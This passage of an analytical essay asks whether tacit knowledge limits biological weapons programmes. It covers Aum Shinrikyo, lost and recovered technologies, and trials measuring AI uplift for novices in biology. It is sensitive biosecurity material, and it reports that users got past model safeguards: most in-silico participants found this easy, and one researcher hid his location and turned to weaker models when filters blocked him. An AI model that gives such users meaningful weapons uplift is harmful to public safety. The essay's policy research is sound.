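Aum Shinrikyo had less time and far less money than a state, though it was rich for a terrorist group. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to weapons of mass destruction after the sect's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections. Members killed people with the nerve agent sarin, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They also attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, but these apparently harmed nobody.

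The best account of these failures is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed senior Aum members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, reviews its findings.

Danzig's explanation is that biology demands more tacit knowledge than chemistry. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria," he said at the launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The comparison is attractive because the biological and chemical projects had the same leader, money and need for secrecy, yet only the chemical one killed anybody.

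But the two projects had different staff. The head of the biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said his expertise did not apply to the bacterial agents the sect had chosen, and Bleek agrees that he lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. The chemists may simply have been better prepared for their task. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* adds that other scholars find tacit knowledge in every science, and that Collins finds it even in using a bread machine. The paper therefore gives some reason to doubt such a sharp line between the two fields.

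Bad management explains at least as much. In 1990 the police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected a raid to follow and dismantled their weapons facilities. Work resumed in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim, with a different organism, so much of what the staff had learned was of little use. The sect also lost know-how when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, according to one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues.

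The sect's worst decision was to carry out its attacks despite signs that its first product didn't work. Animals it was tested on showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it stayed healthy. An experienced microbiologist would probably have found the cause, but anyone could have seen from these results that something was wrong.

Bleek thinks the sect most likely never had a dangerous form of either organism. If so, its later work could not have succeeded, however skilful the staff. He calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several other obstacles would probably have stopped the sect anyway. So nobody can say how a better-run group with the same skills would have done.

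Asahara decided that American officials exaggerated how easy biological weapons were to make in order to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri believed the same warnings and wrote that they had drawn his organisation's attention to such weapons.

### Routine skill and expert judgement

In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, replied to arguments of this kind in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling basic equipment to a senior scientist's intuition. They argue that grouping these skills into one barrier makes it look higher than it is, and prefer to rank skills by how long they take to learn.

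| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual work | Days with a supervisor, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for a beginner, but they claim that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the skills near the top. On that view, Stepnogorsk is a poor guide to what a small group could do, because its staff were adapting an industrial process to supply an army.

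Two figures support the claim that basic laboratory skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems. But most of these people had teachers, and a degree takes years, so the figures are much weaker evidence of how quickly somebody could learn these skills alone and in secret.

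Even basic skills learned in one laboratory can fail in another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who went to a laboratory in New York to learn a single step that universities routinely teach. He mastered it in about a year but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. In SecureBio's terms, he had learned to carry out the procedure but could not yet adapt it. Whether that matters depends on how much adaptation the simplest route to causing harm requires.

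### What would decide between them

The two sides are partly discussing different outcomes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks what it takes to build a weapon that causes mass casualties, while SecureBio asks what it takes to cause serious harm. Both could be right, because a group that cannot build such a weapon might still cause serious harm.

Where SecureBio and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagree, much depends on whether beginners can tell when something has gone wrong. If a project has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right four times in five, his chance of completing all ten at the first attempt is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. If he notices each failure at once and can try every step up to three times, his chance rises to 92 per cent. If he finds out only at the end, three complete attempts give him a 29 per cent chance. SecureBio's case is strongest if most failures are common ones that people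 learn to recognise within months, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's is strongest if they are unfamiliar or stay hidden until later.

Researchers could measure this with harmless organisms. They would give beginners a whole sequence of tasks, let some work with an experienced colleague and others without, and record where each got stuck and for how long. Trials with AI have begun to produce such evidence. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, finds that wrong advice held novices back in one of these trials, in addition to any lack of hands-on skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that beginners could recognise such errors. A trial with harmless organisms would still not show which skills a harmful project needs. SecureBio's scientists can hardly publish a full answer, so outsiders have to take part of their argument on trust.

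Failed covert programmes cannot settle the matter, because there are only a few and each had inexperienced staff, poor management and a need to hide, so nobody can separate the effects of these factors. The interviewer at Hear This Idea worried that the groups willing to break such a strong taboo may have been unusually incompetent, and that the next one might find a good manager. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that secrecy forces a group to choose loyalty over skill. That is plausible for a large programme, but two or three competent friends who trust one another would not have to make that choice.

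These failures do not support SecureBio either. Aum's leaders ignored their own tests, but sensible leaders might also have failed. The record is also incomplete, because historians know mostly about programmes that were exposed, and a group that gave up after a few months would probably have left no trace. Ordinary laboratories and drug companies would provide better evidence, because they move processes between sites openly and can record what went wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the 2016 roundtable that she had begun to apply her framework to civilian projects.

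## How often technologies are lost for good, and how they return

Lost technologies are hard to count because nobody can list what everyone has forgotten, just as historians know mostly about the covert weapons programmes that somebody exposed. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, nevertheless said on the radio that no technology had been lost worldwide. His interviewer, the science journalist Robert Krulwich, expected to find a counterexample within half an hour. According to NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), Krulwich tried carbon paper, engine parts for steam cars, Stone Age hammers and six pages of farm tools from an 1895 mail-order catalogue, and found that somebody still made every one of them.

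Krulwich then asked listeners for suggestions. Physics Today's *Is technology immortal?* (2011) reports that he narrowed them to three: radium suppositories, the memory device in a 1950s jukebox, and the *corvus*, a spiked bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships to board them. Kelly recalls in *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct* that he answered these in turn with radioactive devices for treating the rectum, ferrite cores made for uses other than computing, and gangplanks. Krulwich conceded, though Kelly admitted that the result "may be a game of semantics".

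A gangplank lacks the spike that a corvus used to hold an enemy ship in place. If a gangplank counts as a corvus, a modern flamethrower could count as Greek fire, and hardly anything could refute Kelly. But Techdirt's *Do Tools Ever Die Off?* reports that he had made a stricter bet, that people were still making new copies of every old tool. To win that bet over the corvus, he needed to find somebody who was making one with the spike.

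The catalogue was also an easy test, because a company that sold farm tools by post in 1895 chose simple, popular goods that any competent workshop could copy. The Stone Age hammers are a different problem, because most people who make them now are hobbyists, who may have revived the craft after a long break. Kelly's claim is about what people were making in 2011, so it would hold however many technologies had been lost, as long as somebody had recovered each one by then.

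Krulwich suggested that old methods last because people differ so much in income, tradition and enthusiasm that no method has to be abandoned. Kelly's examples include oxcarts in Burma, hand spinning in Bolivia and collectors of vinyl records. A group that still uses a method can teach it to others, as the Baffin Islanders taught the Inughuit to build kayaks.

### Two searches for real losses

Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who writes about the history of technology, reviewed the usual examples of lost technology and found that few were really lost. He counts a technology as lost only if people can no longer make something that their predecessors could, which excludes extinct plants and devices that probably never worked. Engineers have recovered or equalled most of the rest. He argues that useful technology survives because people write it down or leave objects that others can take apart. He thinks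 that technologies that do disappear usually do so because nobody cares about them. He limits the claim to large, connected civilisations and accepts that small, isolated groups can lose more.

Fortier-Dubois also leaves out feats of exceptional skill, such as Inca stonecutting and Stradivari's violins, because he thinks a sufficiently determined person could become as good. He may be right, but his count then omits much tacit knowledge, the kind most often lost when the people who have it die.

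His other project, a "historical tech tree" of more than 1,550 inventions and the links between them, cannot measure loss either. In Asterisk, he explains that he relied mainly on Wikipedia and generally included a technology if it had its own page there, but a craft that everyone has forgotten has no page. The tree also omits most reinventions, because it normally shows only the first of several independent inventions. He gives the example of the light-emitting diode. The Soviet scientist Oleg Losev made a working version in 1927, and American companies invented it again in 1962.

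Matthijs Maas's survey, *Technically Lost*, finds many more cases of forgetting. He uses the term "prodigal" for technologies that people lost, at least locally, and later recovered or reinvented. Inventors independently invented the submarine in 1776, 1797 and 1879, and the percussion-fused hand grenade in 1861 and 1905. Modern companies lose knowledge too. McDonald's changed the recipe for its special sauce in 1991, lost track of the original, and had to reconstruct it with a supplier in 2004. After Polaroid stopped making instant film in 2008, a group of enthusiasts had to work out the chemistry again.

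In his survey, Maas identifies very few technologies that remain lost and unequalled. At the end he lists only one, the Electronium, an early electronic machine for composing and playing music. Elsewhere in the article he gives another example of a genuine loss, a way of turning corpses into a stone-like material. Its inventor, the nineteenth-century Egyptologist Girolamo Segato, destroyed his notes shortly before he died.

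### Whether a replacement counts as survival

Maas's total is low partly because he has a separate category, "obsolete enigmas", for technologies whose workings remain unknown but whose results people have since matched. The six he lists, some of them doubtful, include Greek fire, a Roman glass that changes colour with the light, and the *polybolos*, an ancient repeating catapult. If these count as permanent losses, his total rises from one to seven. If a technology instead counts as surviving when people can match its results, even the Electronium may not belong on the list of losses, since ordinary computers can now compose music.

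Both ways of counting are reasonable, for different purposes. If the concern is whether an enemy can burn a fleet, the capability has survived in later weapons. But Greek fire should count as lost when the question is whether people can lose knowledge.

Skills and habits may also be lost when a technology is replaced, because the new device often does the job differently. The architectural historians Barbara Penner and Adrian Forty make this point in Places Journal's *Extinct*, and one of their examples is the slide rule, which gave way to the electronic calculator. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but does not place the decimal point, so engineers had to estimate the size of every result themselves. A calculator does the arithmetic better, but its users get no practice in estimating.

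### Whether nobody cared

Fortier-Dubois extends his explanation to the Tasmanians and to Europeans after the fall of Rome, who he thinks had more pressing concerns than boomerangs or concrete. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that people stopped caring about a craft is that they lost it. Penner and Forty cite a similar complaint by the historian Lewis Mumford, that people who used the phrase "survival of the fittest" treated survival as proof of fitness.

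The explanation that people stopped wanting a technology can be tested when there is separate evidence of what they wanted, such as what they spent or what they did when somebody offered them the technology again. It works well for the Ming fleets, which the finance minister opposed while they were still sailing, and for the F-1 engine, since NASA chose other boosters. It fails for scurvy, because the Royal Navy cared enough to keep issuing juice for decades after the juice had stopped working. The Inughuit took up kayaks again once they had teachers, which suggests that they had not given them up for lack of interest.

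The American government lost the ability to make Fogbank because it did not care about keeping it. When it later wanted the material, it at first could not make any. Losing knowledge that nobody cares about can therefore still do harm, because people may come to want it badly.

Population decline is a rival explanation to indifference. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025) notes that researchers often attribute sudden losses of complex technology to a population collapse or the break-up of social networks. If they are right, a shrinking population should lose the crafts that are hardest to copy, as in Henrich's model, even if people still want them, whereas indifference should remove whatever people have stopped using, however easy it is to copy. The Tasmanian record is too disputed to show which explanation is correct.

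### What a count leaves out

Some forgotten crafts must have left no trace, and medieval Arabic block printing came close to being one of them. Craftsmen used it to make paper amulets, and scholars later forgot that it had existed. Schaefer writes in *Malleable Magic* that the Austrian orientalist Joseph von Hammer-Purgstall may have been the first European scholar to notice evidence of it, in two Arabic texts he discussed in 1852. More evidence has accumulated since, partly because some of the amulets survived. If they had all rotted and nobody had copied those two texts, no list of lost technologies would include the craft.

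Researchers have tried to estimate losses of this kind for medieval stories. *Forgotten books*, by Kestemont and colleagues, borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to see. If many stories survive in only one manuscript, many others have probably survived in none. A common version of the method, called Chao1, gives a minimum for the number missing:

missing works = (works surviving in one copy)² ÷ (2 × works surviving in two copies)

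If 40 works survive in one copy and 20 in two, at least 40 others have probably disappeared. The same method implies that at most 53.5 per cent of French tales of chivalry have survived.

Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026), in *On the transmission of texts*, instead simulated how scribes copied manuscripts and accidents destroyed them. They chose rates of copying and destruction that reproduced the pattern in about 2,000 real manuscripts of the same tales. They estimated that 34 to 58 per cent of the works had disappeared, along with more than 95 per cent of the manuscripts. Half of all manuscripts were gone within 22 to 33 years, but losing half the works took nearly 500 years because scribes kept making new copies. Works were most at risk when they were new and few copies existed, and half of those that died out did so within about 40 years.

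Camps and colleagues also applied Chao1 to their simulated manuscripts, for which they knew the true survival rate. It estimated that 87 to 90 per cent of the works had survived, when only 42 to 66 per cent had. The error may be smaller for real manuscripts, whose copies are spread less evenly among works than in the simulation. Still, the test shows that even a method designed to correct for missing evidence can understate a loss.

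These figures do not apply to technology. Norwegian scientists could rediscover how to prevent scurvy by studying nature, but nobody can rediscover a lost romance that way. Still, a new technique may be vulnerable in the same way as a new story. Only Segato knew his method, and he destroyed it by burning his notes.

Successful suppression leaves a different gap in the evidence. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog argues that people become too pessimistic about restraint because it is easy to overlook technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built. Its examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and dozens of cancelled nuclear weapons programmes. Historians know about these cases, but they would not know about a discovery that a government had hidden perfectly and no outsider had repeated. There could be many such secrets or none, so they cannot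 support an argument either way.

Legends have the opposite effect on the count. Maas excludes "memory mirages", supposedly lost technologies that nobody ever had. He thinks Roman flexible glass, which supposedly dented instead of breaking, is very likely a myth, and he doubts that Archimedes set ships on fire with sunlight. Excluding such stories is sensible, but there is a small risk of also excluding a real device that looks like a legend because nobody can reproduce it. Historians might have doubted Greek fire too if fewer chroniclers had described it.

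### The cases compared

The table gives what went missing in each of the main cases, where, for how long, and what people used instead.

| Case | What went missing | Where | Length of gap and way back | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inughuit kayak | Skill, perhaps timber | North-west Greenland | Perhaps a few generations; neighbours taught it | Hunting from the ice |
| Tasmanian bone tools | Use, perhaps skill | Tasmania | No return in over 3,000 years | Disputed |
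| Scurvy remedy | Knowledge of which fruit worked | Royal Navy and wider medicine | About 50 years; research on another disease | Fresh food |
| Wootz steel | Probably the right ore | Everywhere | About a century; study of old blades, with disputed success | Modern steels |
| Roman hot mixing | The practice itself | Apparently everywhere | Over 1,000 years; analysis of ruins | Modern cement |
| Greek fire | Skill, oil supplies and ships | Everywhere | No return in about 800 years | Later incendiary weapons |
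| Fogbank | Staff, records and the role of an impurity | Everywhere, as far as anyone knows | Some years of work; chemical analysis | None adopted |
| F-1 engine | Unrecorded adjustments and suppliers | Everywhere | Nobody has built a new one | Other rockets |
| Obstetric forceps | Nothing; the Chamberlens hid them | Outside the family | Over 100 years; leaks and independent invention | Hooks, which killed the baby |
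| Public-key cryptography | Nothing; GCHQ hid it | Outside the agencies | About three years; independent discovery | Shared secret keys |
| Ming treasure fleets | Will, then experience with very large ships | The Chinese state | No return under the Ming | Smaller private ships |
| Japanese guns | Interest in better guns | Japan | About 30 years to catch up; books and imports | Old matchlocks |
| South African bomb | Will and most documents | South Africa | No known attempt | None needed |
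| Peacock flower as a drug | Interest | Europe, which never adopted it | No return; Caribbean women kept the knowledge | Other herbs |

Five of these technologies disappeared everywhere: wootz, Roman hot mixing, Greek fire, Fogbank and the F-1. People had a workable replacement for all of them except Fogbank, which they also recovered fastest. This fits the idea that a good replacement removes the reason to look for the original, but five cases are too few to prove it, and they are famous cases rather than a random sample.

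### What speeds recovery

People usually recover a technology fastest when someone still practises it. If nobody does, a surviving object helps if its shape shows how it works, as with forceps. It helps less if the technology depends on a process or an ingredient that the object doesn't reveal. The Arabs captured a whole fireship and still did not use Greek fire as the Byzantines did. The missing ingredient for Dhaka muslin, an exceptionally fine cloth from Bengal, was a rare cotton plant. Since its rediscovery, several projects have tried to restore the fabric, according to Maas.

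Maas also thinks that remembering an invention makes it easier to reinvent, even without the design. The evidence is uneven, since such knowledge seems to have helped countries that wanted an atomic bomb more than it helped the Chamberlens' rivals. Perhaps it matters most when somebody has to decide whether to pay for a long and expensive project. A surgeon in 1700 could easily have afforded forceps, but he didn't know what to ask a smith to make.

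Better general science can replace a missing recipe. Chemists found the impurity in Fogbank that its original makers had never known about, and thanks to cement chemistry, builders no longer need to know which Italian hillside had the right ash. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes a study that supports this more broadly. Brian Potter, who writes about technology and industry, used the AI model Claude to estimate when people could first have made each of a wide range of inventions. Most appeared soon after they became possible. Powered flight, for example, needed a light, powerful engine, which put the earliest date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. If people forgot such an invention but kept the science and industry behind it, they might reinvent it about as quickly.

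Potter's exceptions are a reason not to rely on that. People could have had the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete much earlier than they did. His sample also includes only things that somebody eventually invented. It leaves out anything that has been possible for centuries but that nobody has thought of yet, so the true average delay is probably longer.

Whether anyone tries to recover a lost technology often depends on money. The American government paid for five years of work to recreate Fogbank, according to *How humanity forgot more than it ever knew*. NASA never paid for a new F-1 engine, although its engineers had better records than the Fogbank team and complete engines to take apart. A technology can therefore stay lost for decades even if it isn't especially hard to recover.

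### Rates of loss and recovery

A simple calculation shows why the speed of recovery matters as much as the frequency of loss. Its figures are invented for illustration and come from no source. Suppose a society that has a technology loses it at an average rate L per year, and a society that has lost it recovers it at an average rate R per year. Over a long period, the share of time it spends without the technology is:

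share of time without it = L ÷ (L + R)

If people lose the technology once in every 500 years of having it, and take 50 years on average to recover it, then L is 1/500 and R is 1/50. They lack it about 9 per cent of the time. If recovery takes only one year, the share falls to 0.2 per cent.

Surveys such as Kelly's and Maas's mostly measure this share, because they list technologies that are missing now. The share cannot show how often losses happen. It would also be 0.2 per cent if people lost the technology once in 25,000 years and took 50 years to get it back. A short list of missing technologies may therefore mean that people seldom forget, or that they forget often and recover quickly. Maas's long list of prodigal technologies suggests that losses are frequent, although many of the recoveries he lists took centuries.

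Better records reduce L. *Game-Changing Innovations* models this by multiplying the rate of loss by a random number between 0.5 and 0.9 when people invent something such as writing. The researchers chose that range to make their graphs clear and did not measure it. In the example with a 50-year recovery, such an invention would cut the share from 9 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent. In their model, people can also lose the record-keeping invention itself, and the old rate of loss then returns.

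R is constant in the formula, which is unrealistic. Recovery becomes harder as retired workers die and tools rust, and may become easier again much later, when science has advanced enough to make those workers and tools unnecessary. The formula can also give the same result for many short gaps as for a few long ones. A society that loses a technology every 50 years for five years at a time is without it for the same 9 per cent of the time, though gaps that short would give little protection against a dangerous weapon.

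## Whether AI can supply missing hands-on skill

People relearn a lost skill fastest when someone who still has it can teach them, and AI might now do some of that teaching. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from far more text than anyone could read, and it can answer beginners' questions while they work. If it can also teach what documents leave out, a shortage of experienced people would no longer slow a biological weapons programme much, and a country that had let its bomb designers retire could rearm sooner.

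Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the internet alone. Most trials of uplift have been in biology.

### Bad advice and untrained hands

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They think people can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and that language models can supply those words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complicated chemistry to make a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

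The Norwegian shows that one person could do it, but not how many others could, because people who try and give up seldom become case studies. The conversations with the models are also weak evidence about beginners. Brent and McKelvey were checking whether the answers were right, and they knew enough to judge. A beginner would have to judge the answers without that knowledge and then carry them out.

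Ben Ouagrham-Gormley takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She points out that since the 1980s people have claimed that a series of inventions, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, would make expertise unnecessary. She does not expect AI to do so either, because a novice cannot tell whether a model's advice is correct. Even correct advice is only explicit knowledge, so it does not give the reader laboratory skill or the experience to adjust a procedure to local water and equipment. She also objects to defining tacit knowledge as tips that experts could write down if asked. That definition fits what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but not bodily skill or what a team knows only as a group.

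The earlier false alarms are not strong evidence about AI, because a DNA synthesiser, unlike an AI model, cannot answer its user's questions. Her point about checking advice is more serious. Better models should give less bad advice, but if, as she also argues, beginners fail because their hands are untrained, a better model will help them only as far as it helps them practise.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

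*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for 39 four-hour sessions, and the scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

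Together, the five tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find out how to do the task and which supplies to request from a list that included useless ones. Nobody taught them, and they could not write to anyone for help. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main measure was how many people completed all three "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The table gives success rates from Active Site's summary of the trial and from the paper.

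| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, their trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The main result is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

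Other measures favoured AI slightly. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one of them. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

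Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted, on average, that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both what novices could do without AI and how much AI would help.

The trial counts against Brent and McKelvey's claim, at least for the models of 2025. It also weakens the view that laboratory skill passes only from person to person. Growing cells involves keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and the researchers had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. A video is a recorded demonstration, so people could already learn some of the skill that is called tacit by watching a trained person do the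 work and then practising.

Using AI well may also be a skill. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent of its members never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do significantly better at growing cells. The AI group's opinion of the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

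The participants' conditions were easier than those of a real secret project in some ways and harder in others. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or hide, and the assembly task was easier than its real equivalent. But they were not allowed to study at home, and they stopped after 156 hours, while a determined person could go on for years.

The models have also changed a great deal since then. In reflections published by the evaluation organisation METR, one of the trial's co-authors counts four leading models released while it was running. He would like to see a trial like this about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. No trial of similar size using 2026 models seems to have been published yet.

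### Why so few assembled the DNA

Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often gave wrong answers about the DNA assembly task. A reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, shows how much these errors mattered. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. A model with the right information should have been good at this desk work.

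The original paper had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed. That made it look as if clumsy hands had defeated most of them. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to check what they had actually put together in their last attempt:

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
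|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces and the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan and failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore reached the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41 per cent, succeeded. If all 60 who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been the most careful at the bench. These figures also do not show that the models did worse than the internet, since the internet group's success rate was nearly the same.

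The reanalysis supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that beginners cannot reliably spot bad advice. It also suggests that this obstacle is temporary, which would weaken her wider argument. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. SecureBio is not neutral, since it had called the tacit knowledge barrier a myth a month earlier, but the notebook counts do not depend on that opinion.

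The improvement would not remove every difficulty. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed in the lab, and assembling DNA was only one of three core tasks. Only 18 per cent of the AI group produced the virus, and nobody has published a similar breakdown of why the others failed. The reanalysis therefore explains part of the trial's result, but we don't yet know how much of the rest came from a lack of manual skill.

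### Smaller and easier tests

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more encouraging result for AI, but it had only ten participants. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

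Three of the five participants with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would be in the AI group by chance about 26 per cent of the time. By the end of the second attempt, four participants with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the group without AI, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study does not show what either group could have done without that help.

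The study's more useful findings are about how the advice went wrong. In early sessions the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle sound and video, expecting beginners to prefer it. People found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

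Any beginner can see that a red button is missing, but a wrong piece of DNA looks like the right one until the experiment fails. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection therefore applies mainly to hidden errors, and a model could help people catch more of them by explaining how to test each intermediate result.

The gains are much larger when people do not have to do anything by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight groups of difficult biology problems on a computer. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers assigned another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, to work either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

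Beginners with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a likely range of 2.6 to 6.9. Four of the tests also had results from experts who did not use AI, and the beginners with AI beat the experts on three of them. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to information that could also be used for harm.

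The multiple sounds more impressive than the scores. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so outscoring them on a hard test does not show that beginners with AI could replace them.

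The models often did better alone than when a beginner used them, so some users must have ignored good advice or asked for the wrong thing. Letting the model answer directly solves this problem at a desk, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the answer, and the Active Site trial suggests that much of the benefit is lost at that step. The two studies set different tasks and used somewhat different models, so the gap between a fourfold gain and a 1.4-fold gain cannot all be due to manual skill. But both tested models from roughly the same period, and the gap is large enough that test scores are a poor guide to what beginners can do at the bench.

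### People who already know the work

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that users need enough knowledge to check advice, experts should gain from AI sooner than beginners. Anthropic has tested this with written tasks and reported the results in its system cards, the documents companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that AI access nearly doubled the scores of biologists with doctorates on a virus-related planning task. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, such biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, but assessors found no plan fully workable.

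These trials tested planning, not whether experts got more done in a laboratory, which would be harder to measure. The METR article notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would also like researchers to watch scientists use AI in their ordinary experiments and record where it helps. This would suit her argument better than a trial of novices, since she thinks the important knowledge is spread across teams and organisations.

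Some evidence comes from users caught breaking AI companies' rules. Anthropic (2026) describes a researcher outside the United States who hid his location and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The messages were about work that might have made an animal virus more dangerous to people. He appeared to belong to a real research institution and probably had samples of the virus. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of request on its stronger models, so he used weaker ones. The company judged that the weaker models gave him mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing the study.

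Anthropic has an interest in describing the help as limited, but a working virologist plausibly would not need a chatbot to teach him to handle samples. He used it for reading, planning and writing, which take up much of a scientist's time. In another case the company describes, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a user, including the experimental design, in about an hour. AI can therefore speed up a skilled team without supplying any hands-on skill. A programme like the Soviet one, which had thousands of trained people and wasted much of their time, might benefit more than a group of beginners.

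Experienced scientists also have to decide what to try next, and the models are still weak at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. It gave the agents only what the scientists had known at the time, asked them to choose the next step, and marked their answers on 20 to 22 points based on what the laboratory had decided. Of the five agents tested, the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, earned about 41 per cent of the points, and the worst earned 18 per cent.

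The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge, much as the Russian weapons veteran remembered the difficulties only when questioned. But a beginner working with an AI agent, unlike the veteran's questioners, would not know which hint to give. The test may be a little harsh, since a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only sensible one.

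### Laboratories without hands

Beginners would need less manual skill if a machine did the handling. In an automated laboratory, robots move liquids, keep samples at the right temperature and take measurements, following instructions a user sends as code. PCR machines reduced the manual skill needed to copy DNA. Automation could do the same for a whole series of steps, and a language model could write the instructions.

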